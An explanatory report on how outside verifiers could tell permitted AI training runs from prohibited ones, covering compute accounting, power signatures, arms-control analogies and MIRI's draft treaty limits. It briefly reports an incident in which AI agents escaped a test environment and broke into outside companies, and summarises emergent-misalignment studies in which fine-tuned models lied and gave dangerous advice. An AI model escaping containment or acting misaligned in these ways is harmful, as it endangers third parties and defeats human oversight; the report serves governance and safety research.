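# Telling safe AI training runs from prohibited ones by outside observation

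## What a verifier is asked to tell apart

Verifying AI training means checking, from outside a company or country, whether its computer operators keep to a limit on what they may train. Proposed limits range from a cap on the size of a single training run to a ban on particular lines of research. All of them rely on an outsider being able to tell a permitted run from a forbidden one. How well an outsider can do this depends on what the rule forbids and what the outsider may inspect.

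An AI model today is nearly always a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples. Developers do not program the model's behaviour by hand. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during this training.

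### Training and inference

Training proceeds in steps, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides each step into a forward pass, a backward pass and a parameter update. In the forward pass the chips feed a batch of examples, such as passages of text, through the network and compute its predictions. A formula called the loss scores how far the predictions fall from the right answers. In the backward pass the chips work back through the layers and calculate, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. This quantity is the gradient. The update then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which in the simplest version amounts to

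new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient).

The developer picks the step size and other settings, called hyperparameters, and the chips repeat the step thousands or millions of times. For a typical layer, the forward pass takes one matrix multiplication and the backward pass takes two, according to *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power measurements from AI chips. Training on a passage of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model over it. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and call the amount used "compute".

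Developers train a leading model in stages. The first, pre-training, gives the model its broad base of information. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the developer updates the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. All three stages change the weights, so all three count as training runs. The same report attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to the later stages and to extra computation at the time of use, and less to making models larger.

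USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission on China compiled for lawmakers, defines inference as using a trained model to make predictions and perform tasks on new data. Inference needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged. But training can include inference, because a reinforcement-learning run must generate outputs before they can be scored. During that part of the run, its chips do the same kind of work as chips that answer customers' questions.

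### The prover and the verifier

Technical writers on this subject borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover operates the chips and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier is the outside party that checks. Shavit (2023) used these terms in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* to ask for the smallest set of actions a verifier could demand of a prover and still detect a violation with high probability. The prover may be a company answering to its own government, which can fine it, prosecute it and require it to keep records. It may also be a state that has signed an agreement with a rival, in which case the verifier has far less power to compel it.

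In both cases, someone other than the verifier controls the machine. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes this from verification in the usual computer science sense, where engineers check whether they built their own system correctly. An external verifier faces all the same difficulties and must also rely on signals from a party with reasons to mislead.

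Shavit models this party as a "covert adversary", a prover that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The assumption deliberately excludes two kinds of bad behaviour. A state that openly breaks an agreement creates an enforcement problem, which no instrument can help with. A state that turns inspectors away also exposes itself, because other parties can presume a violation from a refusal to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. This leaves the prover that lets inspectors in and hands over records it has taken care to make look right.

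The verifier does not have to catch every violation, because a covert adversary holds back once the risk of exposure is high enough. But it can put little trust in evidence that a cheat could easily imitate, however accurate that evidence is when everyone behaves honestly. If it responded by treating anything unusual as suspect, it would also flag many honest operators. A test's false-alarm rate is the share of permitted activity that it wrongly flags, and a test with a high rate will not stay in use for long.

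### Four kinds of rule

Shavit lists properties of a training run that a verifier could in principle determine, including its total compute, its training data, its hyperparameters and the finished model's performance on benchmarks (standardised tests). Some proposals instead restrict what the chips may do at all. The possible rules fall into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the verifier has to find out | Evidence that bears on it |
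|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No run above X FLOP | How much calculation went into one model | Counts of chips and hours of use, assigned to particular runs |
| Activity | Inference only | Whether any weights are changing | Power draw, network traffic, logs from the chips |
| Content | No training on a forbidden kind of data, by a forbidden method or for a forbidden research aim | What went into the run, and why | Training data, code, records of the run |
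| Outcome | No model with capability or disposition Y | What the finished model can do or tends to do | The model itself, for testing |

A rule based on the size of a training run requires the prover to reveal the least, because the verifier needs only the run's total size and doesn't have to know what the model is for. Such rules are weak for the same reason, since they use size as a stand-in for danger regardless of the model's purpose.

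An activity rule does not depend on the purpose of the work either, and physical measurement can help verify it. Training repeats the same step at a regular rhythm, while a system that serves customers handles a mix of requests that changes from moment to moment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) accordingly models inference as a power draw with no characteristic frequency. A verifier with a power meter can look for the rhythm of training, but the meter would not help with a rule against training on virology data.

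Some content rules are harder to check than others. A verifier with access to the data files could search them, for instance to see whether a text dataset contains code for exploiting weaknesses in computer security, which is one of Shavit's examples. The training method shows up in the training code and the hyperparameters, for instance in the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning. A research aim is harder to check because it may not appear in any file. Researchers can run the same experiment to make a model safer or to make it more capable.

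Under an outcome rule, the evidence comes late because a model must be trained before it can be tested. Baker and colleagues suggest evaluating the model at regular intervals of training compute, which would let a verifier halt a run partway. But the verifier learns only about the checkpoint it tests, and later fine-tuning produces a different model.

Baker and colleagues would disagree with some of this sorting. They think rules that look very different share most of the verification problem, which is to identify the models, data and code someone used so that the verifier can run whatever test the rule requires. They are right about a verifier that has access to those materials, even if only through sealed equipment that reports a pass or a fail. But for a verifier that can only take measurements from outside the building, the kind of rule determines whether there is anything to observe.

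Real rules may also combine these kinds. Shavit gives the example of a rule that if a model has had more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning for code generation, its developer may not train it beyond a performance of Y on certain benchmarks. To enforce this rule, a verifier must measure the compute used, know the training method and test the model. If it fails at any of these, it can't enforce the rule.

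### Three questions

Most of these rules are prohibitions, and a prover cannot show a run that it did not carry out. In Shavit's solution, the prover instead shows which runs it did carry out, and the verifier checks that they account for the use of the prover's chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of monitoring methods, describes the same approach as a way to support "negative claims". A verifier that works from such declarations has three questions to answer.

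- *Did a run take place?* This covers training that the prover never reported, on known chips or hidden ones.
- *Was it the declared run?* A declared run is one whose code, data, size and hardware the prover has stated to the verifier. The question is whether the chips did what the statement describes.
- *Was it safe?* Here the verifier takes the description as true and judges the run, or the model that came out of it.

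The division follows the subgoals that Baker and colleagues set for a verification regime: ruling out undeclared uses of compute, confirming that declarations are accurate, and confirming that the declared uses have the properties the rule requires. Other work focuses on part of this task. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) states its goal as proving that no undeclared workload ran on a computing cluster, which does not include checking whether the declared workloads are safe.

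Suppose a company declares that it is fine-tuning a model for customer service. Power readings confirm that its chips spent nine days training something, but not that it was a customer-service model. The verifier then repeats a sampled part of the computation (a method called recomputation), and the result matches the company's record. This gives the verifier good reason to think that the declared run is the one that happened, but the record may still list data that should raise alarm. Baker and colleagues include this case, the honest but non-compliant declaration, in which a prover openly reports prohibited biological sequence data and hopes that nobody notices.

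A training run is prohibited if it breaks the rule in force, even if it would do no harm. A run that follows the rule can still produce a dangerous model, and a verifier would be correct to certify that run as compliant. Baker and colleagues concede that a limit such as "fewer than X FLOP" may not capture the policy aim behind it, and they leave writing better rules to separate work.

A covert adversary will look for the weakest of the three checks. Suppose a verifier would catch 95% of unreported runs and 90% of misreported ones, but only 20% of harmful runs that are honestly recorded. A prover intent on a harmful run will then report it honestly, and the chance of detection will be 20%. Baker and colleagues make this point more generally: a regime's chance of detection is roughly that of its least reliable part. They also caution that a prover might spread small violations across several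 parts.

### Pacing automated AI research

These distinctions began to matter in practice on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Fortune). It had 1,224 signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

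The timing was partly due to an accident that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier, in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The letter doesn't specify what a pacing rule would forbid. In a report on the letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found the word "pacing" vague and offered its own version. Experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would push its staff and chips away from those activities and towards serving existing models to customers, building applications, or doing research that makes AI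 safer. IFP's thresholds, which are only illustrations, include a certain speed of improvement between successive models and an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

In the terms used above, the trigger mostly concerns outcome, and the restriction that follows mostly concerns content. Size matters little to either. Under IFP's scheme the chips stay busy and total compute need not fall, so a verifier who counted chips and FLOP could see the same figures before and after the change. The figures also would not show whether an AI system or a human had designed a given experiment, which a verifier would need to know to enforce a rule about *automated* research.

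IFP describes the verification field as immature, with barely 50 people working on it worldwide by some optimistic measures, and warns that without better tools "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. It proposes a contest in which teams would try to cheat on mock agreements. Its sample agreements range from easy to very hard to verify. One permits inference and forbids pre-training. Another forbids inference on gain-of-function virology, the study of how to make viruses more dangerous. The hardest allows reinforcement learning only if it aims to increase a model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. IFP suggests that a trusted auditor model might approve each such run, but concedes that the rule "may be impossible to verify in principle". An auditor can read and approve the plan, but the same training method on the same chips might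 also make the model more capable, and whether the rule allows the run depends on which result the developer intended.

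## Why safe and dangerous runs can look the same from outside

IFP's hardest rule depends on what a developer intends, which no instrument can measure. But an outside verifier has a similar problem with much plainer rules, because two runs can differ in their training data and still give the verifier the same observations. If the rule permits one of these runs and forbids the other, they are indistinguishable runs. The argument that such pairs exist has three premises and a conclusion:

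1. Signals that reach the outside of a data centre, such as power draw, running time and network traffic, depend on physical quantities: how many operations the chips perform, how fast they work and how much data they exchange.
2. Many combinations of training data and objective (the result that training rewards) produce the same physical quantities.
3. How dangerous the finished model is depends on the data and the objective.
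4. So these signals alone cannot separate a safe run from a dangerous one.

The argument applies only to whether a run was safe. The same signals may still show that a run took place, and they can expose a false declaration if the declared run would have used a different amount of power.

Statisticians express the strength of this kind of evidence as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observations if the run is dangerous ÷ probability of the same observations if the run is safe.

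The verifier multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, the earlier odds are 1 to 99. Observations that are 20 times more likely in a dangerous run than in a safe one raise the odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Observations with a ratio of 1 leave the probability at 1%.

In practice the ratio is probably close to 1 but not exactly 1. A chip's power draw depends slightly on the numbers it multiplies, so the content of the data has some physical effect. But a meter on the building measures the total power of thousands of chips working on different passages, which averages out most of this variation. The verifier would also have to know which variations are associated with dangerous runs.

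### The same arithmetic on different text

Compute is the clearest case, because a short formula gives a good estimate of it. Let N be the number of weights in the model and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, with twice the arithmetic, adds 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

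6 × N × D operations.

Two runs could each train a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. One uses general text from books and websites, and the other uses the same text but with 0.1% of the tokens (15 billion) replaced by research papers on dangerous viruses. Both runs need 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, both runs finish in about 18 days. At one kilowatt per chip, both use about 4.4 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

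An observer cannot tell safe runs from dangerous ones by their network traffic either. The chips exchange gradients during training, and a gradient contains one number for each weight, so its size depends on the model and not on the training text.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out the work of comparing the tokens in a passage with one another, which grows with the passage's length. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts only those weights. These corrections depend on the network's design and the length of the passages, and a developer can keep the design and length the same while changing what the passages contain.

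### Emergent misalignment

The two runs above are hypothetical, but researchers have trained pairs of real models that differ in much the same way. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. After training on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

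*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control sets that make this experiment useful for judging the argument. The "secure" set pairs the same requests with safe code. The "educational" set keeps the insecure answers but changes the requests, so that the user explicitly asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour in the original study.

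*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a longer list of 48. The original researchers picked the eight after seeing the answers, because they were interesting, but fixed the 48 in advance, so the 6% is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved.

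A verifier would find it particularly hard to tell training on the insecure set from training on the educational set. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, points out that the sets' answers are identical and their requests similar in length and format, so both runs put nearly the same number of tokens through the model. He computed the gradients that examples from each set would produce in an open Qwen model. Gradients from the same set tended to point the same way, while gradients from different sets were often unrelated or opposed. Giordani subtracted the average gradient before comparing them, which removes what the sets have in common and can exaggerate the opposition. Still, the two runs were teaching the model different things using about the same amount of computation.

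If an example averages 500 tokens, fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on 6,000 examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly 25 minutes on one of the chips described above. The pre-training run in the earlier example used ten million times as much compute.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect, but it is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, using the same recipe (5,400 examples, 43 updates). Each version then completed 240 sentences, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the insecure version wrote that the speaker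 fetched a gun.

Only two of the 12 models were reliably worse after training on insecure code than on secure code when the experimenters repeated the training with a different random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a larger effect in bigger models across the whole set. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen datasets, reports no clear relationship with size. It used only one seed for each pairing of model and dataset, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

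The repeats also complicate the premise that danger depends on the data and the objective. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the secure and insecure versions was 0.99 points with one seed, too small to rule out chance, and 2.06 points with the other. Data, method and compute were the same both times, so even a verifier who knew all three could not have been sure how the model would turn out.

The developer's settings can also affect how misaligned a model becomes. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o with 3% of the usual learning rate, which is the step size in each update, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model still learned nearly all of the task. Changing the learning rate means multiplying by a different number, so it doesn't change the amount of arithmetic.

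Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, varying the objective as well as the data. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not after training on the correct ones. To vary the objective, they trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. One run used an automatic grader that rewarded accurate answers, and the other used one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment grew as training with the second grader continued. Because the model writes its own answers in this kind of training, the two runs could come to differ in answer length and therefore in compute. But a verifier who noticed a difference in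 length would not know which grader had caused it.

Some of the reported effects may come from accidental features of the datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples. This was largely due to the length of the answers, and once the experimenters evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Length is one of the few dataset properties that affect compute. A visible quantity such as compute might therefore happen to track the outcome in a particular pair of runs, but a verifier could not count on the same link elsewhere.

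The format of the training data also affects misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They could also predict before training which questions would draw the worst answers, by measuring how close each question was to the training data in the original model's internal calculations. The correlation between distance and the severity of the answers averaged −0.73. Someone with the data and the weights can therefore predict the effect fairly well, but an outside observer reading a power meter has neither.

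However, one of the harmless controls, the educational set, can also produce some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on this set and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training examples, it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero. Comparing insecure with secure code therefore gives cleaner evidence that data can change a model's behaviour, even though the educational set is closer in content to the insecure code.

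These experiments support the argument for one kind of danger, a model's tendency to behave badly. They don't show that a 25-minute run can give a model the ability to design a weapon. The experimenters were studying behaviour, not verification, so the claim that their runs would look alike from outside is based on the runs' matching ingredients rather than meter readings.

### Missiles that inspectors could tell apart

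Arms-control inspectors dealt with look-alikes under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, whose longer range put it outside the treaty. Accounts differ on how alike the two missiles were. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* says they had an identical first stage. The paper it reports on, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), calls them "externally identical". But The Moscow Times (2012) describes the SS-25 as slightly larger, and says US inspectors feared the Soviets might hide an SS-20 inside one.

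This last version of the problem has come up in arms inspections. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the SS-25 missile travelled in a sealed canister that American negotiators argued might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming out of the canister.

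In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and took reference neutron readings, which their Soviet escorts confirmed. At later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50% of the reference. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open it. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random and have it opened regardless of the readings. This let them check the missile itself, since the neutrons only indicated the number of warheads.

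A tolerance of 50% was enough because the instrument only had to tell one warhead from three. The two missiles gave clearly different readings, so the likelihood ratio was far from 1. The neutrons also came from the parts that differed between the two missiles.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. They consider interpretability, the effort to break a neural network into parts people can understand, too immature to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

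Training produces physical signals, including the rhythm in its power draw and the electromagnetic radiation that all computers emit. *AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes attaching a radiation monitor to a system after inspectors have approved it. The approved system's emissions would serve as a reference, like the readings of 1989, and a change could suggest that the operator had altered the system. But this requires an original that inspectors have judged compliant, and a new training run has none. The runs on secure and insecure code performed the same kinds of calculation, so no known emission would serve the purpose that the neutrons did.

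### Size, rules and instruments

The argument is weaker for runs of different sizes. A larger run tends to produce a more capable model, so larger size is evidence of danger. Suppose 90% of dangerous runs exceed some limit on compute, but only 10% of safe runs do. Exceeding the limit then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which would raise a 1% probability that a run is dangerous to about 8%. Once the verifier has taken size into account, the total energy adds little, because a safe run of the same size would use about as much.

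The size of a training run may also become a worse guide to its danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls size "currently a proxy for danger" but expects it to become insufficient. Some large runs may be safe, and their developers may be able to show this with a structured argument backed by evidence. Better algorithms also let developers do more with less compute, and dangers may come from fine-tuning existing models or running inference on them. In the emergent misalignment experiments, a tiny fine-tuning run changed how the model used abilities it had gained in a large earlier run.

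Governments can also base rules on what inspectors can observe. Under the INF Treaty and the later START treaties on long-range weapons, inspectors mostly counted missiles and measured their length, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes. The treaties made this easier by requiring distinguishing features and unique identifiers, and by restricting where equipment could be.

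An AI agreement could allow training only in certain buildings. A verifier observing any other building from outside would then only have to detect training, not judge whether it was safe. The rule would forbid some harmless training elsewhere, and it would not stop a dangerous run in an approved building.

Whether an observer can tell two runs apart also depends on which instruments the prover accepts. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a security chip found in most servers to tie a model's weights to the code and data that produced them. It records a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if the data is altered. The prototype covers only fine-tuning and does not detect harmful data.

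*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that records of this kind might also show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, but that this information may not be very useful until researchers better understand how a model's safety depends on the training method.

The insecure and educational sets show how much each added kind of access would help:

| What the verifier may use | Can it tell the insecure-code run from the educational one? |
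|---|---|
| Total compute | No. The two runs process nearly the same number of tokens. |
| Fingerprints of the data files | Only in part. The fingerprints differ, but they don't reveal which file is harmful. |
| A search of the answers for security flaws | No. The answers are identical, so the search flags both sets. |
| The requests and answers together | Yes, if the reader knows that the user's stated purpose affects the outcome. |
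| Standard questions to the finished model | Yes, in GPT-4o. The insecure version misbehaves and the educational one does not. |
| Questions that resemble the training examples | Less clearly. They also draw bad answers from the educational version of GPT-4.1. |

More access does not always help a verifier tell safe runs from dangerous ones. A verifier who searched only the answers in the training data would flag the educational run for the same violation as the insecure one. Other training data may look harmless even to someone who reads all of it, and a model may behave better when it can recognise a test.

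### Impossible or merely costly to tell apart

Some pairs of runs are impossible to tell apart with a given instrument, and others take many readings. Two runs with the same N and D have the same estimated compute, so an observer who sees only that estimate has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, however many times they look. Repetition helps if each reading carries even a little information. A thousand independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.01 in favour of danger, would give a combined ratio of about 21,000, because the ratios multiply (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰). Real readings are rarely independent, since they come from the same equipment and the same run, so the true gain would be smaller.

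A prover may be able to make a training run look much like inference, but the disguise takes extra compute. In the small-scale tests of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, the one strategy that evaded the detector required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. A determined state might accept that, but it would have fewer chips for everything else, and a verifier who knows how many chips the state owns may notice the shortfall.

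A verifier could tell the run on general text from the run with virus papers by reading a random sample of the training data. Total compute can't separate the two runs, and reading all the data is impractical because one person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 95,000 years to read 15 trillion tokens. If the virus papers make up 0.1% of the passages, a random sample of 3,000 passages would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The prover would have to let a person or trusted software read the sample, and the verifier would have to know that the files were the ones used in training.

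Even then, runs that differ only in their purpose look the same, and any evidence of the difference would have to come from people. Baker and colleagues include three such sources in their verification plan: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

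## Using the size of a run as a stand-in for danger

Most proposals for limiting AI start from a training run's total compute, though this cannot distinguish a safe run from a prohibited one of the same size. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives reasons for basing regulation on compute. A developer can estimate it before a run begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can confirm it without learning what the run is for. Compute also roughly indicates capability, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold spares small developers.

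For international agreements, ease of checking may matter most. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect states to be much more willing to accept rules that they can reliably verify.

### Counting the operations

The previous section estimated compute from the size of the model and its training data. A verifier who can see neither may still be able to count chips:

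training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time.

The operations per second are the chip's rated maximum, and utilisation is the share of that maximum the chip achieves in practice. Chips fall short of the maximum because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, rated at 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In a week it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations at full utilisation and half as many at half utilisation. A verifier who doesn't know the utilisation can assume it is 100% to get an upper limit on the number of operations.

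Energy use can give a rougher estimate of the number of operations. Wasil and colleagues think a verifier could make this estimate by measuring the energy reaching a data centre, but they warn that this method may reveal only large violations.

The rule must also say what counts as an operation. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip in this field, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Two developers could therefore run the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of two.

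### The agreement proposed by MIRI

The most detailed proposal for limits on compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It sorts training runs by size:

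| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored. The developer submits its code, data and estimated FLOP, and needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an already trained model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Anyone could keep running existing models, including those whose training exceeded the limit. A technical body could also exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars and medical technology. To account for different number formats, the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

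These limits are low. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because they expect better algorithms to produce more capable models from the same amount of compute before any treaty takes effect.

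A limit on training is of little use if the verifier doesn't know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each state would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and hand over a list of their locations, chip types and serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network.

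The number 16 follows from the accounting formula. With 8-bit arithmetic at half utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. The operator of an unregistered cluster could therefore enter the monitored range fairly easily but would need a long time to break the ban.

Small clusters may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

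The problem in large registered facilities is that the formula's ceiling is too high to rule anything out. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at half utilisation performs 10²⁴ operations in under six hours, using 16-bit arithmetic. The verifier therefore has to know how much of the work was training and how much was inference, which the treaty permits. A separate article of the draft covers how states would check this.

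### Doing more with less compute

The limit of 16 chips can look needlessly strict. Suppose that someone tried to use them for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025. At half utilisation and with 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 1,980 years. Even with 8-bit arithmetic it would take 990.

But someone evading the ban wants a capable model, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years, the requirement would be 243 times smaller (3⁵), or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same 16 chips could then train an equally capable model in about eight years, or in four with 8-bit arithmetic. Before the end of the sixth year, the run would be small enough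 to escape the ban.

The threefold estimate is at the low end of the published range. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites rates from 3 to 60 times a year, and MIRI says that recent data point to a trend much faster than threefold. The choice of rate makes a large difference to how long the treaty's limits would keep out a model as capable as one trained on 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until the run drops below the ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time until it needs no approval (10²² FLOP) |
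|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.7 years | 4.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Nobody should extend the highest rate very far. After five years at 60-fold, the 1,980-year run would finish in 80 seconds.

The rate is hard to estimate because researchers have to infer it from models that differ in many ways at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one direct check. It groups models of similar estimated capability and picks out each model that used less compute than any before it. If at least three models qualify, it fits a line through them, and the slope gives the yearly saving in compute. A line through three or four models can shift a good deal if one of them is unusual. The paper also measures how much capability rises over time at a fixed amount of compute.

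There may be no single rate of efficiency improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. Developers switched from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in large runs than in small ones. If that is right, part of the yearly improvement came from developers' growing budgets rather than new ideas, and a cheat with 16 chips would gain less than the headline rate implies. A cap on compute might then also slow improvements in efficiency. However, the 88% figure rests partly on extrapolation, so it would be rash to base a treaty's limits on it.

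Other evidence suggests that a cap would not slow new ideas much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used to develop each. Half of them could still have been developed with only eight H100s. This doesn't contradict the finding about scale, because it counts ideas rather than the compute they save. Someone could invent a method on a few chips that saves compute mainly when it is used on thousands.

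Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold rate. If a verifier lowered the limit by a fixed amount each year, another such jump would leave the limit too high. For these reasons, the draft treaty restricts research into better training methods as well as the training itself.

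### Harmless runs above the limit and dangerous ones below it

Any limit on size will catch some harmless runs. MIRI does not think today's leading models are dangerous in the sense that matters to the treaty, though many of them exceed its limit. A large model for driving cars could exceed it too, which is why the draft allows exemptions. But exempting medical or driving models gives up the main advantage of a size rule, because the verifier must then find out what the run is for. The verifier needs to see the data, and a developer has a reason to describe a general-purpose model as a medical one.

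The opposite error is to miss a small run that produces something dangerous. Fine-tuning is the obvious example. Heim and Koessler estimate that it usually takes about 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and the highest share they know of for a large model is 14%. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

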